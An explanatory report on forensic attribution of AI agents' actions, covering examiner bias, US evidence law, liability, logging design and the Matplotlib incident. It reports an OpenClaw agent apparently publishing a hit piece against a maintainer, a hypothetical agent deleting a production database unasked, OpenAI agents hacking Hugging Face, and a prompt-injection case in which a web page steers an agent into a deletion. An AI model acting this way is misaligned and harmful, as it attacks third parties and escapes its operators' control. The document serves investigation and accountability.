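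| Hash chain, with a copy of the latest hash sent at 3:15 | The log contained the request and the proposal by 3:15, and nobody has changed them since | Whether the entries were true and complete |
| Remote attestation | The machine had loaded the approved agent framework | What the model had read, and why it proposed the deletion |
| Hardware key | Someone with an enrolled fingerprint approved this command | Whose finger it was, what the screen showed, and whether the person understood it |

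Together, these findings make it very likely that the agent executed the deletion. To fake this evidence, a thief would need to control the approved machine and get an enrolled person to approve the command. An employee running the command by hand would have to get around the approved framework. But if the same administrator enrolled the agent's key, the security key and the approved software, one dishonest or careless person could undermine all three, so an investigator shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if they were independent.

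The approval also makes this a directed action, because somebody accepted the agent's proposal before it ran. But it doesn't show whether the employee considered the proposal or approved it out of habit. If the employee approves every request, the approval would appear in either case, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. A record of earlier refusals would help, since an employee who had turned down three risky proposals that morning was probably reading them.

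An outsider could still have caused the proposal. If the agent had read a web page with instructions to delete the database and call this a routine repair, it might have shown the employee that description. The employee would then have approved the outsider's decision, even though all the signatures were genuine and the log was intact.

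## Examiner error and the courts' treatment of computer evidence

An examiner has to collect, test and interpret every kind of evidence described so far. A method's published error rate usually leaves out the examiner's mistakes. An examiner might attribute a subagent's transcript to the main agent, or stop looking after finding what the client expected.

An examiner's mistakes can easily outweigh the method's own errors. Suppose a detector flags 97% of machine-written texts and only 0.03% of human ones. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of over 3,000. If the examiner reports the wrong result in one case out of 100, perhaps by mixing up two files, the ratio for a reported flag falls to about 93. A better detector would barely raise that figure, because nearly all the false flags come from the examiner.

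### How background information changes what examiners find

Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same copy of a suspect's hard drive. One group received only basic facts about the case. The researchers also told the other groups that the suspect had confessed, that he or she had a strong motive, or that the police thought someone had framed the suspect.

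How much evidence the examiners found nevertheless depended on what they had heard, as the forensic consultant Bowers (2021) notes in *Digital forensics experts prone to bias, study shows*. Those who thought the suspect might be innocent recorded the fewest traces, and those who knew of a motive recorded the most. Examiners with the same background information also differed in what they observed. According to the legal magazine The Justice Gap, Sunde and Dror thought this low consistency showed "a serious and urgent need for quality assurance".

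The experiment measured disagreement and bias, not an error rate. If two examiners list different traces from one drive, at least one list is incomplete or contains something irrelevant, but that doesn't show how often their final conclusions would be wrong. The groups were also small, averaging about 13 examiners each. Bastian, in *New Study Reveals Digital Forensic Examiners Inclined to Biasability*, calls the study the first of its kind, so the size of the effect is still uncertain.

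Missing a trace is especially dangerous when an examiner must decide whether an agent acted on its own, because concluding that it did depends on finding no instruction anywhere. An examiner who has heard that "the AI went rogue" may search less thoroughly, and each missed instruction makes the agent look more autonomous. If the employer has said that the employee confessed, the examiner may instead stop searching at the first message that sounds like an order.

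Sunde and Dror recommend giving examiners only the background they need for the task and testing them with fake cases that they believe are real, according to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*. Limiting the background is hard with a transcript, because it mixes the evidence with the employee's complaints about colleagues and the agent's apologies. A second person could extract the commands and their times, so that the examiner can establish what ran before reading anyone's explanation.

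### Why one error rate may describe no actual case

*Digital Investigation Techniques*, NIST's review of the science behind digital forensics (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), concluded that the field rests on a firm foundation in computer science. The review deliberately left out how well examiners use the techniques and how they manage bias, so it doesn't support a particular examiner's findings, though a lawyer could easily quote it as if it did. In a separate NIST study, examiners in different laboratories analysed test cases and showed that they could answer difficult questions about phones and computers, but there were too few participants for statistically significant conclusions.

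In their review, Lyle and colleagues are sceptical of error rates for digital tools. They explain that an error rate is useful only for random errors, while digital processes tend to have systematic errors, which recur whenever certain conditions hold. A laboratory instrument, by contrast, may give slightly different readings each time, so its average error is informative.

Suppose a forensic tool attributes every "user" message in an agent's transcripts to the human operator. It will be right about sessions that a person started but wrong about every session that another agent started. If agents started a tenth of the sessions in a test collection, the tool's measured error rate would be 10%, but the rate within any particular session is either zero or 100%. The examiner needs to know when the tool fails and whether the session in question is one of those cases. Lyle and colleagues call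 this kind of assessment error mitigation analysis and consider it the correct way to manage uncertainty. SWGDE's *Establishing Confidence in Digital and Multimedia Evidence Forensic Results*, guidance from a working group of practitioners, also warns that statistical error rates can be inappropriate or misleading in this field.

The argument is convincing for software that copies disks or reads files. It's much weaker for attribution, where examiners also rely on classifiers of writing style and timing that make statistical errors. An error rate measured on similar material is essential for those classifiers.

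Tests of over 250 widely used forensic tools found mostly minor anomalies. But Lyle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every combination of tool, computer and evidence, and that a file's meaning can change when its software changes. The second limitation is serious for agent frameworks because they change quickly. Lyle and colleagues also warn that examiners may struggle to detect changes intended to mislead.

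### Expert evidence in US courts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to assess whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. NIST's *Confidence in Digital Forensic Results* (2021) lists the factors a judge may consider:

- whether anyone has tested the method
- whether it has been through peer review
- its error rate
- the standards that control its use
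- whether experts in the field generally accept it

The presentation describes these as "Guidelines, Not Rules", so a judge can admit a method with no known error rate, or exclude one whose published rate comes from very different material.

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the jury or judge, that it is based on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment states that the party must show each of these is more likely than not. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating these points as questions of weight for the jury instead of using them to decide whether to admit the testimony.

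Examiner error falls mainly under the last requirement. Suppose an expert says that the agent wrote the email blaming the employee's colleague, and cites a detector's low error rate on documents averaging 750 words. If the email has 60 words, the opposing lawyer can accept that the detector works and still argue that the expert applied it unreliably.

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not cover AI output that a party presents without an expert. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, gives the example of facial recognition results from a witness who merely "pressed the button". Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to such output. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the public could comment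 until February 2026.

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. It revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence, and to require notice to the other side. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026, and that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Any version is at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg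 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

If the company's IT manager showed a court a detector's score, or a chatbot's summary of 1,000 transcripts, the draft rule would probably apply, because a human witness would need expertise to reach the same conclusion. It probably wouldn't apply to the agent's list of commands, which is closer to an ordinary business record. The agent's written reason for deleting the database might not be covered either, since explaining one's own action isn't normally expert testimony. Furman thinks the hearsay rule is also unlikely to apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The judge would then have to assess the agent's explanation, one of the least reliable parts of the transcript, under more general rules.

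A party must also show that a log is what the party claims it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do so with evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, which examines federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that the rule conflates authenticity with reliability. The distinction is important for agents' records because a transcript can be the genuine file from the employee's laptop and still contain a false explanation.

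### Blaming malicious software: R v Caffrey

Defendants blamed software for their computers' actions long before AI agents existed. In September 2001 an attack disrupted computer systems at the port of Houston, Texas. Investigators traced it to the computer of Aaron Caffrey, a teenager in England. At his trial in 2003, Caffrey accepted that his computer had launched the attack but said hackers had taken control of it with a Trojan horse, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. The prosecution's expert had found no trace of such a program. The defence replied that it could have erased itself, and the jury acquitted Caffrey.

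The two sides agreed about where the attack came from but disagreed about who had chosen to launch it, as often happens when an operator blames an agent. Suppose an examiner's search would find traces of a Trojan in 80% of the cases where one had been present. Finding nothing would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for the Trojan explanation and lower its probability from 50% to about 17%. A civil court could rule against the defendant on that evidence because it needs only to find a claim more likely than not, but an 83% probability of guilt is well short of what a criminal conviction requires.

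*Caffrey* doesn't bind later courts, because it was a jury verdict. Juries don't give reasons, so the jurors may have believed the Trojan account or only thought it possible.

An operator who blames an agent is in a stronger position in one way, because the agent was certainly on the machine and could run commands. The claim is also easier to check, because an agent usually leaves a transcript and its model vendor may have a log. If the operator says the agent acted alone but has deleted the transcript, a court might reasonably ask why. The court should be more cautious about drawing conclusions from missing runtime logs, because OpenClaw deletes those automatically.

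### Trusting the computer: the Post Office cases

The opposite mistake is to assume that a person is responsible for whatever the computer recorded under their account. Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, for offences such as theft and false accounting. Its main evidence was often a shortfall shown by Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu.

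In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that some of these changes could look as though the branch had made them. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

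A legal presumption had made the prosecutions easier. Until 2000, a party relying on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster had little chance of finding such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025, but this did not itself change the law.

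Even if the computer had been perfectly accurate, its records wouldn't have justified inferring that the subpostmaster caused a shortfall, because Fujitsu's staff could alter the same accounts. The employee in the database example faces the same problem, because presuming that the server's log is reliable wouldn't help establish whether the employee or the agent deleted the database. The employee may also be unable to get the best evidence, because the employer controls the laptop and the vendor controls its own logs. A fair procedure would require whoever relies on the log to disclose which other people or software could use the account.

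### Why authorship matters if the operator is responsible anyway

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, thinks that blaming an agent should make no legal difference. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. He promised to resist the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and compared an agent to a hammer, whose user should suffer the consequences. He said that in many cases where AI companies had described agents as breaking loose, audit trails showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it".

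That description doesn't fit the best-documented case, the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack something, which may be what Ferguson had in mind, but it hadn't asked them to hack that company.

Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. Ferguson also took a narrower position in a 2024 dissent than the hammer comparison suggests. The dissent argued that the provider of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. Applying that test would require evidence of what people asked for and what they knew.

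Intent is even more important under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents' actions. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, attributes the difficulty to the Act's requirement that a person "intentionally access" a computer. If the employee ordered the agent to break into a supplier's server, the employee intended the access, but if the employee asked only for a repair and the agent broke in to find a password, it's much harder to say that anyone did. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise considers a knowing break-in by a person clearly criminal, but the same act by an agent more complex. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may offer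 no clear-cut answer.

Congress could make intent less important. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley argued for the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He was planning legislation to make technology companies liable for their agents' attacks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Three Harvard scholars propose a scheme that borrows from medieval English law on dogs, which made owners answerable for dangerous animals. The scheme sorts AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*). Its hardest category is the "wolf", a dangerous system with no identifiable owner.

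Under a rule like Hawley's, a victim might win compensation without proving who chose the harmful action, but authorship would still affect several other decisions. A negligence claim depends on who failed to take reasonable care. If the employee ordered the deletion, the careless act was probably the order. If the agent initiated it, the question is whether someone was careless in giving the agent access to the live database or turning off approvals. Brinsa gives the example of an employee who asks an agent only to draft a reply to a customer. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent discloses private information, the employee, employer and developer all contributed, and the employee's part may be the smallest.

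The company also has to decide whether to discipline the employee and whether to repair the agent. Suppose 40 employees use the same agent, and it deleted the database without being instructed to. If the company only dismisses the employee, the other 39 will still be using software that might do it again. If the employee instead ordered the deletion, restricting only the agent would leave someone who may be careless or malicious with access to the company's systems.

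Courts have had few chances to decide who authored an agent's action. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and isn't seeking damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but didn't blame the agents in its reported response. By contrast, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case about a chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

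### Testing examiners on cases with known answers

Several of the studies described above tested detectors against known answers. Wang and colleagues knew which browser sessions came from students, and Horikawa and colleagues knew which commits carried an agent's credit line, although they couldn't be sure that humans wrote all the others. These studies measured how well software identifies who executed or worded something. No examiner in them investigated a whole incident or decided whether an agent had acted on its operator's orders.

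A study of that kind could use test companies with realistic but worthless data. Volunteers would work with agents on laptops until a database was deleted. In some cases, the researchers would have the volunteer delete it by hand or order the agent to delete it. In others, the order would come from a planted web page, or from a memory file that the volunteer later restored to its original state. A hidden recorder would capture every key press, file change and message to the model, so the researchers would know the correct answer in each case.

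Autonomous deletions are harder to produce, because telling the agent to act autonomously would be an instruction. The researchers could give many copies of the agent the same repair task and keep the runs in which it deleted the database unasked. They could pair each of these with a run in which a volunteer ordered the deletion at the same point. Each volunteer could also write down beforehand what their request was meant to allow, so that the researchers could distinguish actions the agent initiated from those it derived from an ambiguous request.

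Examiners who hadn't helped create the cases would receive the evidence and give separate answers on who executed the deletion and who decided on it. Some would get only the laptop and others would also get the vendor's log, so the researchers could measure how much the log improves accuracy. They could measure bias as Sunde and Dror did, by telling some examiners that the employee had confessed and others that the agent had malfunctioned before.

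The study would need to be large. If examiners have a true error rate of p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Thirty cases without a mistake therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake, or about 475 with one mistake. The 0.03% in the detector example at the start of this section comes from the same formula. Pangram 4.1 wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human documents, and 3 divided by 9,687 is about 0.03%.

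To show that examiners blame the agent for fewer than 1% of human deletions, the researchers need 300 human deletions. They need another 300 deletions by agents to measure the opposite error. Ten examiners studying the same 30 incidents wouldn't be an adequate substitute, because one misleading incident could fool all ten. If each case took an examiner a day, the 600 cases would take 600 working days. A first study might more realistically aim to show that each error rate is below 5%, which takes about 60 cases of each kind.

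The researchers should report separate results for cases where volunteers tried to frame the agent, since a low error rate on honest cases could hide a high one on these. They should also report how often examiners answered "indeterminate", because an examiner who always gave that answer would never blame the wrong party but would not help settle a dispute.

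## Weighing the evidence together: the Matplotlib blog post

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a small change to the library. The account that had submitted it then published a blog post attacking him by name. Most of the kinds of evidence described so far bear on who was behind the attack, but the public has never seen the agent's transcript.

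In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) explains that Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved. The account, MJ Rathbun, proposed a change that made one operation about 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)*, the attack appeared on the account's blog within 30 to 40 minutes. It ran to about 1,100 words, accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy for making similar improvements to the library, and attributed the rejection to "insecurity, plain and simple". A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the steps and some of the commands under headings such as "Counterattack". A third post was an apology, which heise's *WTF* quotes: "I crossed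 a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer".

### The operator's account

Six days after the attack, someone claiming to be the operator published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several vendors so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

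The operator had told the agent to schedule its own checks for mentions on GitHub, to answer comments and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator claims to have written only "you should act more professional" after the attack drew complaints.

Outsiders can't verify any of this. Before the statement appeared, Shambaugh had asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send a unique key and post it from one of the agent's accounts. That test, like a statement on the agent's blog, establishes who controls an account but not whether that person is telling the truth. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack without explaining why.

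In the denial, as Shambaugh quotes it, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is a confession if read literally. The operator almost certainly left out a "not", because the words come between a denial of ordering the attack and a denial of reading it first.

### Three explanations and the clues for each

Shambaugh published odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Who or what produced the post | Who or what decided on it | Shambaugh's odds |
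|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent | The agent | 75% |
| Directed | The agent | The operator, who ordered or approved it | 20% |
| A person posing as an agent | A person, perhaps using a chatbot | The person | 5% |

**Timing.** The account was active on GitHub for 59 hours without a long break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came 8 hours in. Shambaugh initially called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but activity through the night shows only that software was running the account. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so the plot mostly reflected when American users were online.

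The agent's posts have many stylistic habits that people associate with language models, such as dashes, bold text and short questions that introduce a point. The operator's statement rambles and contains spelling mistakes. It also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests to Shambaugh that the operator wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences are fairly good evidence that a model worded the attack and a person worded the statement. But the agent would also have worded the attack if the operator had ordered it, and a person posing as an agent could have used a chatbot.

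A reader of Shambaugh's blog made a more useful argument about style, that the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts to be the agent's own idea. An order from the operator could explain the change in tone, but so could the fact that the agent was rejected for being an AI. The agent's blog had 26 posts from five days, so an investigator could check whether earlier setbacks had provoked anything similar.

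**The personality file.** OpenClaw agents read a text file, SOUL.md, that describes their character. The version the operator published begins by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". It includes advice to have strong opinions and to push back against humans who try to intimidate the agent, but also the rule "Don't be an asshole". It contains no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found it remarkable mainly for being so tame.

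The file makes it easier to believe that the agent attacked Shambaugh unprompted. However, the file came from the operator, who had a reason to supply an innocent explanation. Someone who would write such a file might also be more likely than most people to order an attack.

Shambaugh considers that the operator may have written the file's combative lines, or that the agent may have added them, since OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise it. The operator claimed not to know when two of the lines appeared, one beginning "Don't stand down" and the other about free speech. Both show signs of a human author. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", and the "Don't stand down" line is the only one in the published file with curly apostrophes, like those in the operator's statement.

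The apostrophes are a modest clue, because phones and some language models also produce curly ones, and the agent could have copied the line from elsewhere. Copies of a text may also not preserve them. The AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's post has straight apostrophes throughout, so an examiner working from that copy would not see the difference.

The file shaped the agent's general behaviour, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't show whether anyone ordered this post. If the operator's account is true, the attack would probably count as derived from an ambiguous instruction under Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, because the operator had asked the agent to post often about its dealings on GitHub and let it decide how to respond.

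According to Longterm Wiki, the account described itself in comments as an AI assistant, refused to share its personality file and mentioned "my human operator". In a later comment, it claimed that MJ had deployed it under its own account name. It also said there that MJ had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", but only after the incident.

That order of events supports the operator, but the operator's account includes neither phrase, only the message about acting more professionally. The agent may have invented or paraphrased the instructions, or the operator may have left some out. Shambaugh first called the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight, but later listed it as evidence that the agent acted autonomously.

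**Motives and later behaviour.** The anonymity and the six-day wait fit an operator who ordered the attack and wanted to hide behind the agent, but they also fit a negligent one. Soon after the story spread, somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent. This could suggest a profit motive, but Shambaugh suspects opportunists launched it, and the agent's account had been closing messages about cryptocurrency as spam.

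Shambaugh also argues that a troll would be unlikely to apologise and then attack nobody else. That is some evidence against a deliberate stunt, although an operator alarmed by the reaction might have ordered the apology. Shambaugh says the attack stayed online after the apology and takes this as a sign that no operator was present. The sources conflict on whether it stayed up, as heise found the post still accessible, while Longterm Wiki reports that someone removed or renamed it. The operator says the agent had reported the complaints, so leaving the post up would show indifference more than absence.

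### A rough calculation

Likelihood ratios can show how much each clue contributes. The probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose the three explanations start out equally probable, and that 59 hours of continuous activity has a probability of 0.9 if an agent was running the account and 0.05 if a person was posing as an agent.

| Explanation | Probability before | Probability of the 59 hours | Probability after |
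|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 33% | 0.9 | 49% |
| Directed | 33% | 0.9 | 49% |
| A person posing as an agent | 33% | 0.05 | 3% |

Each explanation's final figure is its probability of producing the activity divided by the sum of the three probabilities (for example, 0.9/1.85). The impostor explanation becomes very unlikely. The other two started equally likely and remain so, because an agent would have been equally busy under both.

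The 59 hours of activity make autonomy 18 times as probable as an impostor. That is close to the 15 to 1 implied by Shambaugh's odds, so the activity could account for nearly all of Shambaugh's confidence that an agent was involved. The only statistic on Shambaugh's list that favours an impostor is the estimate that people were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook. That figure appears to be the share of accounts that Li found to have irregular timing, and irregular timing is poor evidence of human involvement.

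The three explanations also don't cover the possibility that an agent ran the account for the full 59 hours but the operator wrote this one post with a chatbot and published it through the same account. The activity is no evidence against this.

Shambaugh favours autonomy over direction by 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1, and that preference has to come from other clues. The 30 to 40 minutes between the rejection and the attack might favour autonomy slightly. A scheduled check could easily have found the rejection in that time, whereas an operator would have had to notice it and decide to retaliate. If agents acting alone respond that quickly in 80% of cases and operators give an order that quickly in 40%, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of autonomy. But the operator said the agent reported comments as they came in. With those alerts, an angry operator could have reacted almost as fast as the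 agent, and the ratio would fall towards 1.

The starting odds are just as uncertain. It would be better to base them on how often agents like this one attack people unprompted, compared with how often operators order such attacks, than to assume equal odds because they simplify the arithmetic. On 12 February, before getting the activity data or the personality file, Shambaugh thought it "more than likely" that no human had told the agent to do this, partly because people tend to leave OpenClaw agents unsupervised.

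Researchers could estimate the first rate by repeating the rejection with test agents, but they would have to guess which model to use and trust that the operator supplied the right personality file.

### Counting one source five times

Much of the evidence for autonomy comes from the operator. Shambaugh's list includes the operator's denials of having ordered the attack or read it beforehand, the operator's claim to have offered guidance only afterwards, a personality file that explains the behaviour, and a post by the agent that reproduces most of that file.

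Suppose an operator whose agent acted alone would supply all five items. Suppose also that an operator who ordered the attack would admit it half the time and otherwise lie, telling a consistent story that included all five. Each item then has a probability of 1 if the agent acted alone and 0.5 if the operator ordered the attack, so taken alone it has a likelihood ratio of 2.

An operator who decides to lie will supply all five items, so the probability of getting the whole set under direction is still 0.5. The correct ratio for all five is therefore 2, which turns even odds into a 67% probability of autonomy. Multiplying the five ratios would treat the items as independent and give 32, or a 97% probability of autonomy. That would cut the probability that the operator ordered the attack from 33% to 3%.

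The match between the operator's file and the agent's may not be independent confirmation, because the operator controlled the agent's machine and could publish to its blog, so an invented file could have appeared in both places. The agent's comment about receiving guidance afterwards deserves somewhat more weight because it appeared before the operator came forward. An operator could still have planted it, but would have had to prepare the story earlier.

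Evidence that software ran the account has the same weakness. The night-time activity, the regular intervals and the long posts published faster than a person could write them all follow from the use of software. If an examiner gave each a ratio of 18 and multiplied them, the result would be 5,832 to 1 against an impostor, even though a person with a simple script and a chatbot could produce all three.

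Shambaugh doesn't seem to have made this mistake, since 3.75 to 1 is less than the 4 to 1 that two independent clues with a ratio of 2 each would give. An examiner can avoid it by grouping the clues by source and judging each group as a whole. For the operator's story, that means estimating how likely this operator would be to tell all of it if the agent had acted alone, and how likely if the operator had ordered the attack.

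### The missing prompts

When Schneier (2026), in *Malicious AI*, linked to Shambaugh's account of the episode, a reader, Daniel Feenberg, replied, "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." Another reader answered that people with experience of OpenClaw considered the episode technically possible. That addresses whether an agent could have done it, but Feenberg's objection was about whether this one did so unasked. Willison (2026) described the bot's account as autonomous enough to answer the rejection with a link to its own blog post. Longterm Wiki quotes his caution that an operator could easily prompt a bot to behave this way.

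Feenberg is right that the public evidence can't establish autonomy with certainty. It probably favours autonomy slightly, but when the operator's statements are counted as a single source, little evidence distinguishes an autonomous attack from a directed one. Shambaugh's 75% is defensible as a personal judgement, but an investigator classifying the decision should record it as indeterminate.

Later accounts have tended to omit this uncertainty. *No One to Blame* (2026), which uses the case to test a framework for finding gaps in accountability, refers to the agent's "autonomous attack". Shambaugh's own summary encourages this, since it says the agent acted autonomously although the same post gives a 25% chance that it didn't. The AI Incident Database is more careful, putting "Allegedly" in its title for the incident.

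Shambaugh has argued that it makes little practical difference whether the agent or its operator authored the post, because agents make targeted harassment easy whether or not a person directs them. That is a reasonable view of the general danger, but a reader objected that it lets people who deliberately misuse agents pass off their decisions as software errors.

The session transcript would have been the most useful record, particularly the part between the rejection and the attack. If the operator wrote "publish something about this maintainer", the operator directed the attack. "You respond, dont ask me" would have been general permission from someone who may not have known an attack would follow. A complete transcript with no order to attack would suggest that the agent authored it, unless the agent's memory or personality files contained such an order.

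*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that OpenClaw has no central server, so the only transcript may have been lost if the operator deleted the virtual machine after shutting down the agent. Copies of the operator's messages might survive in the chat app they were sent from.

Two other files could have narrowed the possibilities. One was the task records described in OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*. If they showed that a routine check for mentions had started the run that produced the attack, a fresh order would be less likely, though still possible. The other was the history of the personality file, which Shambaugh also asked for. Dated copies would show whether the "Don't stand down" line was there before the rejection, and might help to show who had added it.

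The model vendors may have had the best evidence outside the operator's control. The operator switched between vendors, but the one whose model wrote the attack would probably have received any order to write it in the same conversation. Searching the vendors' logs for a distinctive sentence from the post could identify that vendor, if its logs from that night still existed.

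## What agent frameworks would need to record

The records most likely to show who ordered the attack on Shambaugh were on a machine that only the agent's operator controlled. Developers could build agent frameworks that leave better evidence, since a framework already handles the messages between the operator, the model and the tools. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's security staff need such records because ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, but not why the agent did it or what the user intended.

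A log field helps with attribution only if its contents would differ under at least two of the rival explanations. The table applies this test to the case of the deleted database.

| Field | Two explanations it separates | How it separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call, arguments and result | The employee typed the command, or told the agent to run it | Only the agent's commands pass through the framework |
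| Credential used | The employee typed the command, or the agent chose it | The agent has its own key |
| Authenticated source of the trigger | The employee told the agent, or a thief did so from the employee's account | The employee's request came from a session opened with a security key |
| Link from parent agent to subagent | The employee told the agent, or the agent chose the deletion | A "user" message may be the main agent's work |
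| Exact text sent to the model | The agent chose the deletion, or outside content redirected it | An outsider's order would appear in a web page or email |
| Model version and vendor request number | The employee typed the command, or the agent chose it | The vendor can confirm that the model proposed it |
| Versions of instruction and memory files, and who changed them | The employee told the agent, or the agent chose the deletion | An old version may contain an order that someone later removed |
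| What the approver saw and answered | The employee directed the deletion, or the agent chose it alone | An approval makes it a directed action |
| Synchronised time | A thief sent the command, or the agent did | The agent's command reaches the server just after the framework sends it |

The five explanations make ten pairs, and these fields can distinguish the two explanations in nine of them. The remaining pair is the employee typing the command and a thief typing it with the employee's password. Neither involves the agent, so a complete framework record could show only that the agent hadn't run the command. The company would need sign-in records or typing patterns to tell the employee from the thief.

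### What the fields must contain

The label "user" isn't enough to identify what triggered the agent. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the documentation for exporting Claude Code's logs, the entry for a submitted prompt also covers turns that Claude Code starts on its own. A useful entry would identify the account, the device and how the account holder signed in. For a scheduled task, it would also identify who created the task and when, so investigators could trace the weekly deletion in May to the employee's request in March.

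When several agents work together, AWS recommends putting a shared identifier in their messages so that investigators can reconstruct which agent called which. The framework should create that identifier itself. OpenClaw similarly sets its own tracing headers on requests to models, replacing any that a plugin supplies so that the plugin can't fake a request's origin.

The framework should store the exact text the model received, after any shortening. An investigator could then check, for example, whether the text at 3:12 still included the employee's noon warning never to touch the live database. The main log can hold just a hash of this text, with the text itself in a more restricted store. The hash lets an investigator check that nobody has changed the text, but it can't be used to recover the text if someone deletes it.

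The record should also show exactly what the approver saw. The dialog described in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* shows the command, its arguments, the folder it will run in and the agent's identifier. OpenClaw ties some approvals to those exact arguments and that folder, and tries to block a script that has changed since the approval. But its documentation warns that approvals are "not a per-user auth boundary", so an approval doesn't establish who gave it.

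A vendor request number lets investigators match records without relying on clocks. Claude Code can also send a tracing identifier with each request that goes directly to Anthropic, and this identifier links its own record to Anthropic's. A database server usually has no such number, so the framework still needs to record the time accurately and estimate how far off its clock might be.

### An example record

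Suppose the company's framework keeps all these fields, and this is its entry for the deletion:

```
record:      48213
time:        2026-06-09 15:12:15.20, clock error under 0.05 s
trigger:     message at 15:09:02 in employee 212's session,
             opened at 15:08:40 with that employee's security key:
             "The update keeps failing, please repair it"
parent:      main agent, session A91, tool call 17
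agent:       subagent, session A91-3
context:     400 kB, hash 5b1e...c07a, full text in restricted store
model:       example-model-4.1, vendor request req_7Kd2
files:       instructions version 12, changed 2026-05-20
             by administrator 4
             memory version 31, changed 2026-06-09 14:30:08
             under employee 212's login, in a text editor
tool call:   shell: dropdb --force customers
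approval:    command and server name shown at 15:12:06;
             "yes" at 15:12:14 with employee 212's security key
credential:  the agent's database key, fingerprint 91c4
result:      success at 15:12:15.87
```

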